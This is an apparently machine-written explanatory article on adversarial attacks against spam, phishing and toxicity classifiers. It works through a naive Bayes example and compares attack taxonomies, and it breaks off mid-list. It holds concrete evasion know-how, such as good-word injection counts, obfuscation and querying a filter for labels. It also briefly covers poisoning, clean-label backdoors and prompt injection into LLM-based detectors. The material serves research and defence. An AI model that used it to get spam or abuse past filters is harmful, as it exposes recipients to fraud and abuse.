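# Adversarial attacks on text classifiers: corrupted features, distorted content and the types of attack

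## How a text classifier reaches a decision, and where it can be attacked

A text classifier is a program that assigns a message to a class, such as spam or legitimate, abusive or acceptable. Mail services run classifiers on incoming mail, and websites run them on comments. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a classifier choose the wrong class. Usually the attacker wants a harmful message to pass as harmless, but occasionally the aim is to get somebody else's legitimate message blocked. In *TCAB*, a collection of 1.5 million attacked texts, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) trace the practice back nearly twenty years to the spammers who first evaded mail filters.

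Three classification tasks routinely face opponents of this kind. Spam detection separates unsolicited bulk mail from legitimate mail, known as ham. Phishing detection looks for messages disguised as coming from a trusted sender to obtain passwords or other sensitive information. Abusive-language detection, as Asthana and colleagues set it up, sorts comments from Wikipedia talk pages, news sites and similar places into toxic and non-toxic.

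Wording determines a text's class more fully in some classification tasks than in others. A comment is toxic because of what it says. However, *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering* (Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, 2000) points out that blind mass-mailing makes a message spam, whatever its content. Text filters can catch spam only because most of it shares a distinctive language and range of topics. A spammer can therefore reword a message heavily and it will still be spam, while someone who rewords an insult that heavily may remove the insult.

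In the notation of Asthana and colleagues, a classifier f maps a message, written as a sequence x = (x₁, …, x_N), to a label. The attacker looks for a changed message x′ such that f(x′) ≠ f(x), ideally with only small changes. The true label is the class a careful human would assign, and the predicted label is the class the classifier assigns. An attack fully succeeds when it changes the predicted label but not the true label.

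### From message to features

Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues explain in *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters* that a filter usually decodes a message and splits its text into tokens before classifying it. Tokens are the units into which a classifier divides text, and in older filters they are simply words. An attacker can exploit this step because the text the program extracts may differ from the text the recipient sees on screen. For instance, if a spammer places words inside an image, the recipient can read them, but they never become tokens.

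The program computes features from the tokens and bases its decision on them. Androutsopoulos and colleagues used the simplest kind of feature, which is 1 if a given word is present and 0 if it is not. They ranked the candidate words by mutual information, which measures how much a word's presence or absence reveals about the class, and kept between 50 and 700 of the best. Features can also describe non-textual properties, such as whether the mail has an attachment or how many odd characters it contains. Androutsopoulos and colleagues report earlier experiments by Sahami and colleagues in which adding such properties and hand-picked phrases raised recall, the share of spam caught, from 94.3% to 98.3%, and precision, the share of blocked mail that really was spam, from 97.1% to 100%.

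An attacker can affect the classifier's decision only by changing these features. An edit to the message can therefore change the decision without any reader noticing it, while a conspicuous edit has no effect if it leaves the features the same.

### A small filter in numbers

The simplest way to turn features into a score is naive Bayes, the method behind the early statistical spam filters. The filter below was trained on 1,000 spam and 1,000 ham messages, with numbers made up for illustration. For each word, it stores how many spam messages and how many ham messages contain it.

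| Word | Spam messages | Ham messages | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | 200 | 20 | 10 |
| prize | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| click | 120 | 30 | 4 |
| meeting | 10 | 50 | 0.2 |
| regards | 20 | 100 | 0.2 |
| agenda | 5 | 25 | 0.2 |
| attached | 30 | 150 | 0.2 |
| complimentary | 15 | 10 | 1.5 |
| award | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |
| press | 16 | 20 | 0.8 |

The likelihood ratio in the last column is the word's frequency in spam divided by its frequency in ham. "Free" occurs in 20% of the spam and 2% of the ham, so it is ten times as likely to appear in a spam message as in a ham message. A ratio above 1 is evidence of spam, and one below 1 is evidence of ham. Words with a ratio below 1 are called good words.

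Bayes' theorem says how to combine such evidence. The odds that a message is spam equal the prior odds, before anything is known of the text, multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the whole text. This filter treats spam and ham as equally common, so the prior odds are 1. The "naive" step is to assume that, within each class, words occur independently of one another, which allows the filter to multiply their separate ratios. For a message that reads "free prize click":

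- likelihood ratio = 10 × 10 × 4 = 400
- spam probability = 400 / (400 + 1) = 0.9975

"Meeting agenda attached" scores 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, a spam probability of about 0.8%. A word missing from the table doesn't change the score, as if its factor were 1.

The independence assumption is false for real language, as Androutsopoulos and colleagues concede, but many studies have found the method surprisingly effective. The table shows the kind of error the assumption causes. Suppose every message with "prize" in it also contained "free". The pair would then occur in 50 spam and 5 ham messages, so its ratio should be 10. The filter gives it 100 because it counts the same evidence twice.

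Working filters differ from this small one in two ways. The formula of Androutsopoulos and colleagues also scores absent words. "Regards" is missing from 98% of the spam here and 90% of the ham, so its absence points slightly towards spam. Scoring all seven absent words this way would raise the small filter's ratio for "free prize click" from 400 to about 533. Working filters also use smoothing. Without it, a word that had occurred in five spam messages and no ham would have an infinite ratio and would by itself decide how any message containing it was classified. The version in *Naive Bayes and Text Classification I* (2014) therefore adds 1 to each count and 2 to each total, which lowers that word's ratio to 6. The small filter has no zero counts, so it doesn't use smoothing.

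### The threshold and the retraining

The filter turns the score into a decision by comparing it with a threshold, which depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Androutsopoulos and colleagues show that if blocking a legitimate message is λ times as bad as letting a spam message through, the filter should block only when the odds of spam exceed λ, or equivalently when the probability of spam exceeds λ / (1 + λ). They tried thresholds of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.999, which correspond to λ of 1, 9 and 999. The highest suits a system that deletes blocked mail, and the other two suit one that returns it to the sender with instructions for trying again. "Free prize click", at odds of 400 to 1, is blocked at the first two thresholds but gets through at the third. A higher threshold therefore protects legitimate mail but makes the filter easier to evade. The small filter uses 0.5, so it blocks a message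 whenever the ratio exceeds 1.

Some filters have a third label for uncertain cases. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, studies SpamBayes, an open-source filter that combines word scores with its own rule and labels a message ham up to 0.15, spam above 0.9 and "unsure" in between. Other filters base only part of the score on the wording. In the version of SpamAssassin that Karlberger and colleagues tested, a message counted as spam at 5 points, and the Bayesian component could contribute at most 3.5. A single link on a list of known spam addresses could add more than 10. Against such a filter, an attacker who neutralises every suspicious word may still fail because of the link.

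Filters have to be retrained to keep up with changing mail, which lets outsiders influence their training data. Nelson and colleagues assume an organisation that retrains its filter periodically, for example every week, on the mail its users have received. If the filter retrains on all mail, whatever the attacker sends becomes training data. If people label the training mail by hand, the attacker's messages still enter, correctly labelled as spam. Even a filter that retrains only on its own mistakes is open to messages that an attacker designs to be misclassified.

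NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides attacks in the same way. An evasion attack alters the message at the deployment stage, once the model is finished, while a poisoning attack alters what the model learns at the training stage. Good-word injection, obfuscation and synonym replacement are evasion attacks, and label change is a poisoning attack. NIST also lists control of the model's parameters and of its source code among an attacker's possible capabilities. The sender of an email normally has neither, but has full control of the message body without breaking into any system.

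### Neural classifiers

Most current classifiers are neural networks, which differ from the small filter first in their features. Each token becomes a vector, a list of perhaps 256 numbers that the network has learned. *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the traditional method, which splits the text at spaces and punctuation and looks up each word's vector in a table. This method has the same weakness as the word counts above, because a misspelt word is not in the table and the program replaces it with a general code for unknown words. Ordinary typos can cause this without any attacker. The paper cites typo rates of 16 to 19 percent in queries that people type, and notes that spammers' rates are much higher.

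Subword tokenisers such as WordPiece, BPE and SentencePiece reduce the problem by breaking an unfamiliar word into smaller parts from a fixed vocabulary (32,000 parts in the comparison by Bursztein and colleagues). A misspelling then no longer drops out of the text, but it produces a different series of parts, whose vectors may or may not resemble those of the intended word.

The other large difference is context. The small filter gives "free" a ratio of 10 in both "free prize" and "feel free to call". A transformer, the type of network behind BERT and GPT-2, recomputes each token's vector from the tokens around it, so word order and neighbouring words affect the result. In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) turned these two models into spam filters by adding a classification head, a final layer with one output for spam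 and one for ham, and continuing the training on labelled mail. After two passes through the training data, both filters classified about 98.8 to 98.9 percent of test messages from the Enron email collection correctly. Tang and Li also cut each message to its first 32 tokens, a common way to save computation, so any later text cannot affect the classification.

### Language models that take instructions

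A general language model can classify without any such training if it is prompted to. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) gives a complete example, tested on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3. The prompt assigns the model the role of an email security analyst and lists what to look for: urgent or manipulative tone, suspicious links or sender domains, requests for sensitive information, irregular grammar or style, and lack of professional structure. The email follows, and then an instruction to return only one of two labels. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Zero-shot and Few-shot Phishing URL Detection* (2026) uses the same approach for web addresses, with 0 and 1 as the labels. Its zero-shot prompts contain only the instruction and the address, while its few-shot prompts also include some labelled examples, which take the place of a training set.

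If a classifier returns only a label, the operator has no threshold to adjust. In *Trustworthiness Calibration Framework for Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 and LLaMA-3-8B therefore return a confidence score with the label. Such scores tend to be too high, so the study rescales them with a factor fitted on separate validation data.

Prompting also adds a point of attack that the older filters lack. The email enters the model in the same stream of text as the operator's instructions, and it may contain instructions of its own. The naive Bayes filter can't follow such instructions because it only looks up their words, as it does with any other text.

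### What the attacker knows

An attacker's ability to exploit these weaknesses depends on their access to the classifier. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, and black-box if the attacker has little or no knowledge and can at most submit inputs and observe the output. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. Few spammers have white-box access, and researchers study it mainly to learn how a system performs in the worst case.

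An attacker with white-box access to the small filter can read the table, but one with black-box access has to infer it from the filter's output. If the filter returns its probability, the attacker can see that deleting "free" from "free prize click" lowers it from 0.9975 to 0.976, while deleting "click" lowers it only to 0.990, so "free" must carry more weight. If the filter returns only the label, both trials come back "spam" and the attacker learns very little. A neural network has no such table, but an attacker with white-box access can still compute from its parameters which replacement would shift the output most.

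The terms vary across the literature. In *TextAttack*, an open-source library of attacks, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) divide an attack into four parts: a goal that defines success, constraints on permissible changes, a transformation that generates candidate changes, and a search method that chooses among them. They call a transformation "black-box" if it needs no knowledge of the model, even though the search method then queries the model repeatedly. Asthana and colleagues allowed their attacks up to 500 queries for each text. That many queries are easy to run on one's own computer but much harder to send to a mail provider, which may notice them.

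An attacker could also train a private spam filter and study it in place of the target. Karlberger and colleagues reasoned that this could work because spammers send the same material to very many people, so filters in different places should learn similar scores. Their evidence is indirect but fairly strong. In three public spam archives from 2006, on average about 80 of the 100 most frequent words in one month's spam were also among the top 100 of another month.

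### Measuring success

Attack success rate is the share of attacked messages that the classifier misjudges. The hard part is deciding which messages count as attacked. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* describes an attack on a classifier of film reviews. The classifier misjudged 43 of the 200 reviews before they were altered. The software skipped those, attacked the other 157 and succeeded with 128, a success rate of 128/157, or 81.5%. Accuracy after the attack, the share of all 200 reviews that the classifier still got right, was 29/200, or 14.5%.

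Other researchers give the same name to different quantities. *TextDecepter* (2020) subtracts accuracy after the attack from accuracy before it, which for this run would be 78.5 − 14.5 = 64 percentage points. Tang and Li use the false negative rate, the share of all spam that passes as ham, which also counts spam that would have passed unaltered. If all 200 texts had been spam, that rate would be (43 + 128)/200, or 85.5%. The same attack therefore scores 64, 81.5 or 85.5 depending on the definition. These scores differ less when the classifier makes few errors before the attack, as with Tang and Li's fully trained filters, which missed between 0.9 and 3.3% of unaltered spam in the two email collections.

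Asthana and colleagues narrow the denominator differently, by attacking only toxic comments that the classifier had recognised as toxic on their abuse datasets. They reasoned that few people want an innocent comment flagged. Their rates for abuse detection therefore measure how often an attack hides abuse, but not how often one could get an innocent person's comment removed.

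## Corrupting features or distorting content: how attacks are sorted

A spammer who wants "free prize click" to reach an inbox can tamper with the filter's training data, add innocent words, respell the suspicious words or replace them. Each method can make the filter mislabel the message, but what the recipient reads depends on the method. If tampering with the training data works, the spammer can send the original text unaltered, whereas replacing words may slightly change the offer.

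One way to sort attacks is by whether they corrupt features or distort content. Feature corruption changes what the classifier extracts from a message, or what it has learned, while the harmful message still reads the same to a person. Content distortion changes the wording that the reader receives, which may alter the meaning.

The division between feature corruption and content distortion is a working one, not a standard one. The closest published wording seems to be in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks* (Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano, 2018), which describes attacks as usually consisting of "corrupted features or distorted inputs" but defines neither term. Its abstract describes comments with respelt insults as "distorted", although under the definitions above, a respelt insult that people can still read is feature corruption.

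TextAttack's documentation makes a similar distinction without naming it. It explains that two images with different pixels can look identical, but two different texts can always be told apart, so an altered text can resemble the original only in some respect. It illustrates two ideas of an adversarial example with DeepWordBug, which misspells words, and TextFooler, which replaces them with synonyms.

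### The two test questions

Two questions place an attack:

1. Does the reader still receive the harmful message in the same words?
2. What changed: the learned weights, the extracted tokens or the wording?

The first question has to take priority because every evasion attack must change the features to work. In synonym replacement, for example, the sender writes "complimentary" and the small filter no longer finds "free". If a change in the extracted tokens were enough to make an attack feature corruption, all evasion attacks would belong in that category. An attack that changes the harmful wording is therefore content distortion, whatever else it changes. If the wording survives, we use the second question to determine which part of the classifier's work the attacker has corrupted.

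Poisoning and label change corrupt what the classifier learns, which in the small filter is the word counts behind the likelihood ratios. Adding good words and obfuscating bad ones do not change those counts, but they corrupt the features the filter extracts from a message. An added "meeting" gives the filter one more token to count, and a respelled "free" gives it one fewer. In both cases the recipient still reads the original offer. Synonym replacement distorts content because it changes the wording of the offer the recipient reads.

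Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, partly support this placement by calling the obfuscation of spam words "an attack on the feature set". However, one of their example attackers, a "shifty spammer", also replaces common spam words with rarer synonyms, and they treat this as the same kind of attack. That is reasonable for their purpose, since both methods get spam past a finished filter. The difference matters more for defence. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano could counter obfuscation by restoring the plain spelling before scoring a comment, but this doesn't work against synonym replacement because the original word is no longer in the message.

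### Cases near the boundary

Good words pass the first test most clearly when the recipient cannot see them. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, mention fake HTML tags, which add material to the message source that a mail program doesn't display. The filter may count that material, while the recipient sees only the original message. Spammers also hide text in real email in other ways.

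Visible good words are less clear-cut. In an experiment on toxic comments, *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (2019) used a program that split each comment at a random point, looked in each part for the longest run of non-toxic words, and appended such a run to the end. A reader sees the comment followed by odd repetitions of itself, but the insult keeps its wording and meaning. If "the same words" in the first question refers to the harmful words, visible good words are still feature corruption, since the message can still do harm even though they may make it look strange.

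That reading fails when an added word changes the meaning of the others. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano also tested what they call a polarity attack, which inserts "not" before an insult so that the comment denies what it previously asserted. Similarly, if someone added a sentence to a phishing email saying that the text above is an example of fraud, the email would become a warning. Both edits only add words, as good-word injection does, but they distort content. One therefore has to apply the test to the finished message, not just to the editing operation.

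In one experiment, obfuscation had most of its effect on a classifier while the text was still easy to read. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano generated 1,000 variants of each of 24 toxic comments at each of two strengths, using lookalike symbols, stray punctuation and repeated letters. Their examples at the lower strength are easy to read, but at the higher strength some insults have so many extra marks and letters that a reader has to piece them together. With a cut-off of 0.5 on the toxicity score, the average variant passed as acceptable for 18 of the 24 comments at the lower strength and 22 at the higher.

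If a reader can't recover the word at all, the attack has become extreme content distortion and has usually failed. Barreno and colleagues point out that obfuscated spam may sell less, which limits how much obfuscation is worthwhile. Similarly, an insult may not offend anyone if readers can't make it out.

A very light edit can have a similar result if it produces another word. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) notes that deleting or inserting random characters changes a word's form and possibly its meaning. Deleting the "r" from "free" gives "fee". The small filter then loses one of its two strongest indicators of spam, but the reader sees an offer that costs money.

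For some attacks, the answer to the second question also changes over time. A presentation on the open-source filter SpamAssassin (2004) describes spam padded with words typical of conversation. When users train their filters on it, the filters become biased towards treating legitimate mail as spam. Suppose the small filter's owner adds 40 such messages to the training data, each containing "meeting" and correctly labelled as spam. The word now occurs in 50 of 1,040 spam messages instead of 10 of 1,000, and its likelihood ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.96, so it is barely a good word any more. Each message was a good-word attack on the extracted tokens when it arrived, and it also became a poisoning attack on the learned counts once the filter had trained on it.

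Older writing on spam makes this overlap confusing. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) uses "poisoning" to mean adding words to a message, now called good-word injection, whether or not the filter ever trains on that message.

### Feature space and problem space

Research on malware has a better-established distinction with a confusingly similar name. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) separates the problem space, which contains real objects such as programs, images or texts, from the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers a classifier works with. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into a feature vector x, so φ(z) = x. For the small filter, z is the message and x has a 1 or a 0 for each word in the table.

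In a feature-space attack, the attacker looks for a change δ to the feature values x that makes the classifier assign x + δ to a chosen class t. Pierazzi and colleagues measure progress with f_t, the highest score of any other class minus the score of t. The classifier chooses t when f_t is below zero, so the attacker tries to make f_t as low as possible.

A problem-space attack has to change the object itself. The attacker looks for a sequence of edits T such that the classifier assigns φ(T(z)) to class t and the edited object T(z) satisfies four constraints:

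- The attacker must be able to make the edits.
- They must preserve the semantics that matter to the attacker.
- The result must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The edits must survive preprocessing, such as a program that cleans up the input before classification.

The main obstacle is that the feature mapping usually cannot be inverted. The attacker may know which feature values would fool the classifier but not know of an acceptable object that has them. Satisfying the constraints can also change other features, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features and write as η. The edited object then has the features x + δ + η instead of x + δ.

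In the small filter, changing the feature-space entry for "free" from 1 to 0 lowers the likelihood ratio of "free prize click" from 400 to 40. To keep the offer in a real message, the spammer could replace "free" with "complimentary". But "complimentary" is also in the table, with a ratio of 1.5, so the message's ratio becomes 60. The extra factor is a side effect of preserving the meaning. A respelling of "free" that isn't in the table would bring the ratio to exactly 40. The size of such side effects depends on the classifier. In their comparison of attacks, Pierazzi and colleagues record none for the text attack, which combined character and word edits against a classifier that used learned word vectors.

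The two distinctions are independent. Feature space and problem space describe where the attacker works, while feature corruption and content distortion differ in what reaches the reader. A spammer can send messages but not vectors, so good words, obfuscation and synonym replacement are all problem-space attacks, although the first two are feature corruption and the third is content distortion. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes a pure feature-space attack, which shifts the vectors of words without altering the input sentence and so produces no text for the attacker to send.

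Feature-space attacks are still useful in research. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the limits that real objects impose on the features. If researchers can show that no permitted change to the features fools a classifier, they don't need to look for a message that does. However, a successful feature-space attack guarantees a real attack only if the attacker can also create an acceptable object with any permitted combination of features.

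The constraint on semantics is the closest to the first test question. Pierazzi and colleagues note that nobody can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent, so they define equivalence by a set of tests that both versions must pass. Such a test can run both programs and compare their output. Because text cannot be run, people ultimately have to read both versions.

Pierazzi and colleagues' own attack on Android malware detectors closely resembles hiding good words in spam. They copied code from harmless apps into malicious ones and placed it behind conditions that are never true. The classifier counts the harmless code, but the phone never runs it, so the app behaves as before. Hidden good words similarly affect the classifier's decision, although the recipient never sees them. Program analysis can remove code that never runs, just as a mail filter could discard text that the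 recipient would not see. To prevent such removal, the researchers chose conditions that an analysis program would struggle to recognise as always false.

Their formal account covers only evasion, not poisoning or label change, in which an attacker can succeed without altering the message that the classifier later misjudges.

### The established taxonomies

Wittel and Wu sorted spam tricks into four groups. Tokenisation attacks split or modify important words, for instance with spaces or HTML layout. Obfuscation attacks conceal the content through encoding or letter substitution. Weak statistical attacks add random material, while strong statistical attacks add material chosen using an educated guess about the filter or feedback about which messages arrived. The two statistical groups differ in what the attacker knows, so random visible words and fake HTML tags both count as weak attacks.

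Wittel and Wu mention some spam that fits none of their groups: messages containing only a few words or links, and random characters meant to defeat filters that recognise exact copies of known spam. They have no group for synonym replacement, though they suggest that spammers might one day generate or transform whole messages using a vocabulary of good words. They also have no group for poisoning, though they note that users who mark legitimate mail as spam cause problems for a filter shared by a whole organisation.

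Barreno and colleagues sort attacks by their relation to the classifier, along three axes that combine to give eight kinds of attack. A causative attack influences the training data, while an exploratory attack exploits a classifier without affecting its training. An integrity attack lets harmful messages through, while an availability attack gets legitimate messages blocked or otherwise denies service. A targeted attack is aimed at one particular message, and an indiscriminate attack at any message in a broad class.

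The scheme normally puts adding good words, obfuscation and synonym replacement in the same category, exploratory integrity attacks. It is good at separating attacks by what a defender must protect, but it doesn't distinguish these three quite different ways of editing a message. It also covers attacks that don't need to mislead a text classifier. In one of its examples, a spammer forges the victim's address as the sender of a large campaign, and the victim's inbox fills with bounce messages and angry replies.

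Label change is clearly causative, but it fits awkwardly into the taxonomy because Barreno and colleagues assume that the learner can obtain the true labels of its training data. Their main examples of poisoning work with correct labels. In one, the attacker rearranges the words of a future spam message into a harmless message and sends it, so that the filter learns to associate those words with legitimate mail.

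The NIST taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by the type of AI system, predictive or generative, as well as by the stage of the attack and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive systems, evasion is a single entry under violations of integrity, so the three ways of editing a message again fall into one category. Poisoning has several entries, including targeted poisoning, backdoor poisoning (which plants a behaviour that a trigger sets off) and clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker leaves the labels correct. The index has no separate entry for false labels. Indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that a language model processes, appears only under generative systems. A phishing detector made from a prompted language model belongs under both types, since it uses a generative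 system for a predictive task.

Researchers in natural language processing usually sort attacks by the size of the unit they change. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (2019) uses the common division into character-level, word-level and sentence-level attacks. *Text-CRS* (2023) lists four word-level operations (substituting synonyms, reordering, inserting and deleting) and two sentence-level ones (paraphrasing a sentence and inserting irrelevant ones). Adding good words can thus be a word-level or a sentence-level attack, depending on whether the attacker adds single words or whole sentences.

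Edits of similar size can affect meaning very differently. The spam study that noted the risks of character edits lists both synonym and antonym replacement as word-level attacks, although a synonym is supposed to keep the meaning of a sentence and an antonym is supposed to change it. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) gives more weight to this difference. It separates paraphrase, synonym substitution, character substitution, and word insertion or removal, and considers which constraints each is meant to satisfy. For example, a paraphrase preserves meaning by definition, and a system designed to produce perfect paraphrases must also keep the text grammatical and unsuspicious.

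Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, object that sorting whole attacks by the size of the unit exaggerates their differences. Many attacks differ in only one component, so a trivial modification can move an attack into another category. They instead sort the components, using the division into goal, transformation, constraints and search that Morris and colleagues introduced with TextAttack. One of the attacks in TextAttack's own table, HotFlip, shows how this works:

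- Its goal is any wrong class.
- Its transformation swaps words, guided by the model's gradients, which show how the output would respond to small changes in the input.
- Its constraints limit how many words may change and require each new word to match the part of speech and be close in meaning, as measured by word vectors.
- Its search method is beam search, which keeps several promising partial solutions at each step.

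The scheme is useful for comparing experiments because it can show that two attacks differ in only one component. Even one such change can matter, since removing the constraint on meaning could turn a careful rewording into nonsense. The constraints are the most important component for distinguishing corrupted features from distorted content. They specify what the attacker tried to preserve, but they can't establish that a reader would agree it was preserved. Roth and colleagues limit their survey to edits of individual tokens that leave the rough sentence structure intact, so they exclude full paraphrase. They also exclude poisoning.

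Roth and colleagues use "targeted" differently from Barreno and colleagues, who use it for attacks on one chosen message rather than any message. For Roth and colleagues, a targeted attack aims for one particular wrong class, and an untargeted attack aims for any wrong class. With only two classes, such as spam and ham, there is just one wrong class, so their distinction disappears, while the one Barreno and colleagues make still applies.

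The table places the five types in each scheme.

| Scheme | Good words | Obfuscation | Synonym replacement | Poisoning | Label change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working division | Feature corruption: extracted tokens | Feature corruption: extracted tokens | Content distortion | Feature corruption: learned weights | Feature corruption: learned weights |
| Pierazzi and colleagues | Problem space | Problem space | Problem space | Not covered | Not covered |
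| Wittel and Wu | Weak or strong statistical | Tokenisation or obfuscation | No group | No group | No group |
| Barreno and colleagues | Exploratory, integrity | Exploratory, integrity | Exploratory, integrity | Causative, integrity or availability | Causative, though they assume true labels |
| Size of unit | Word or sentence | Character | Word | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Roth and colleagues, by transformation | Inserting words | Replacing, inserting, deleting or reordering characters | Replacing words | Not covered | Not covered |
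| Vassilev and colleagues | Evasion | Evasion | Evasion | Several entries, by aim and method | No separate entry |

The working division puts four of the five types on one side. It also groups obfuscation with poisoning, although a defender has to counter obfuscation in incoming messages and poisoning in the training data. The schemes of Barreno and colleagues or NIST are more useful for deciding what to protect. The working division is better suited to deciding which successful attacks still require evidence that the harmful message survived.

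### Three things called a change of label

Changing or "flipping" a label can mean three things in the literature on these attacks. In the first sense, label change is one of the five attack types, in which an attacker gives training examples the wrong class before the classifier sees the message the attacker cares about.

In the second sense, the attacker flips the prediction, so the classifier labels a message spam before the edit and ham afterwards. This is the goal of every evasion attack. Whether the prediction flips depends on the classifier as well as the text, since an edit that fools one filter may have no effect on another. Asthana and colleagues therefore insist that one can understand a text attack only in the context of the classifier it targets.

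In the third sense, the edit changes the true label. When Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano insert "not" before an insult, a careful human may no longer consider the comment toxic. They cite a rude sentence that Google's toxicity model scored at 89%. After someone negated the sentence, reversing its meaning, the score fell only to 83%.

The second and third senses can be related precisely using y(x) for the true label of a text x and f(x) for the predicted label. The classifier makes a mistake on an edited text x′ when f(x′) ≠ y(x′). Suppose it correctly labelled the original comment toxic. If an edit changes only the prediction, the classifier accepts an abusive comment and the evasion attack succeeds. If the edit changes only the true label, the classifier flags an acceptable comment, which is the aim of the polarity attack. If the edit changes both, the classifier is still correct. The simple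 criterion f(x′) ≠ f(x) counts this last case as a success for the attacker and misses the polarity attack.

An attack that changes a text's true label can still succeed, depending on what the attacker wants. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017) requires an altered comment to remain as abusive as the original while its toxicity score falls. It contrasts this with a method for disguising an author's gender, which rewrites a text so that a classifier assigns it to a chosen gender. That method still succeeds if a human reader agrees with the classifier, because the author only wants the disguise to work.

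An attacker can also corrupt training data without changing any labels, by altering examples so that a model misclassifies them. In *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023), the attacker takes a training example from the target class and replaces words until a model assigns it to another class. The attacker then adds the example to the training data with its original, correct label. Because the model classifies the altered text as the other class, the correct label has much the same effect as a false one, but someone checking the labels by hand would find no errors.

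The third sense seldom matters for spam, but it can arise in abuse detection whenever an attacker replaces a word. Methods that choose substitutes with similar word vectors can return antonyms because, as Roth and colleagues note, "fast" and "slow" occur in similar contexts and have similar vectors. If an attacker replaces an insult with a milder word and the classifier then accepts the comment, the attack will count as successful in a study that measures only flipped predictions, even though the classifier may have been right.

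## Good-word injection: adding harmless words to outweigh the harmful ones

Good-word injection leaves the harmful text as it is and adds words that the classifier counts as evidence of a harmless message. It works because a filter like naive Bayes combines the evidence from every word, including words that the sender added only to influence the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, take the logarithm of the odds, which turns the product of likelihood ratios into a sum:

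log(odds of spam) = log(prior odds) + Σ log(likelihood ratio of each word)

Each word has a weight, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate messages. The filter blocks a message when the sum of its words' weights exceeds a threshold. The formula doesn't limit how much evidence of spam the good words can cancel.

In the small filter, the weights of "free", "prize" and "click" are 2.30, 2.30 and 1.39, which add up to 5.99. Each good word with a ratio of 0.2 has a weight of −1.61, so four of them outweigh those three words.

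| Text of the message | Likelihood ratio | Spam probability |
|---|---|---|
| free prize click | 400 | 0.9975 |
| + meeting | 80 | 0.99 |
| + agenda | 16 | 0.94 |
| + attached | 3.2 | 0.76 |
| + regards | 0.64 | 0.39 |

The message gets through after the fourth word if the threshold is 0.5, and after the third if it is 0.9. The first two words barely change the probability, although each divides the odds by five.

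Repeating "meeting" would not help against the small filter, which only checks whether a word is present. According to Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006), the POPFile filter counted every occurrence of a word, and spammers could exploit this to get their mail delivered. Against such a filter, writing "meeting" four times would have the same effect as adding four different good words, so the spammer would need to find only one.

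The added words can be visible or hidden, as in hidden text salting. Outside spam, adding "love" to hate speech can have a similar effect on an abuse detector. In each case, the attacker has to know which words the classifier associates with harmless text.

### Guessing the good words

Lowd and Meek tested several ways of choosing which words to add against two filters, which they trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, also known as logistic regression. Both have a weight for each word and a threshold, but naive Bayes computes each weight from that word's own counts, whereas logistic regression adjusts all the weights together to fit the labels.

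Lowd and Meek set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that they attribute partly to users' labelling errors. They then rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Any list of words whose weights add up to −1 will therefore get half of the blocked spam through. They compare methods by how many words this takes.

Adding random words from an English dictionary made a message look more like spam, because on average the words had positive weights in both filters. Lowd and Meek's explanation is that most email was spam by then, and much of that spam already contained random words. Karlberger and colleagues add that many dictionary words are rare in legitimate mail, so filters tend to score them as neutral or suspicious. The small filter has one such word, "complimentary", which sounds harmless but has a ratio of 1.5.

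Frequent words worked better. Lowd and Meek took the most common words from Reuters news articles, written English, spoken English and Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. Depending on the filter and the source, a spammer would have needed 845 to 2,110 of these words. Common words are weak evidence that a message is legitimate because spam contains them too. In the small filter, "press" has a ratio of 0.8, and it would take 27 words of that strength to outweigh "free prize click". Karlberger and colleagues cite estimates of 50 to 1,000 words for this method.

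The frequency-ratio attack uses words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam. Lowd and Meek divided each word's frequency in English text by its frequency in a public spam archive and took the words with the highest ratios. This is close to how naive Bayes computes its weights, but with public text in place of the users' private mail. With the best source of English text, the attack needed 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. These results are the source of the figure of about 150 words that Karlberger and colleagues repeat.

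That figure assumes that the spammer picks the right source, but without feedback a spammer wouldn't know which to use. The Reuters articles were best against naive Bayes but worst against maximum entropy, where they required 735 words. The reverse was true of the Usenet posts, which required 257 words against naive Bayes.

### Finding them by querying the filter

A spammer who has an account behind the filter can send test messages and see which ones arrive. Lowd and Meek's method needs only the label:

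1. Start with a legitimate message that passes and a spam message that the filter blocks.
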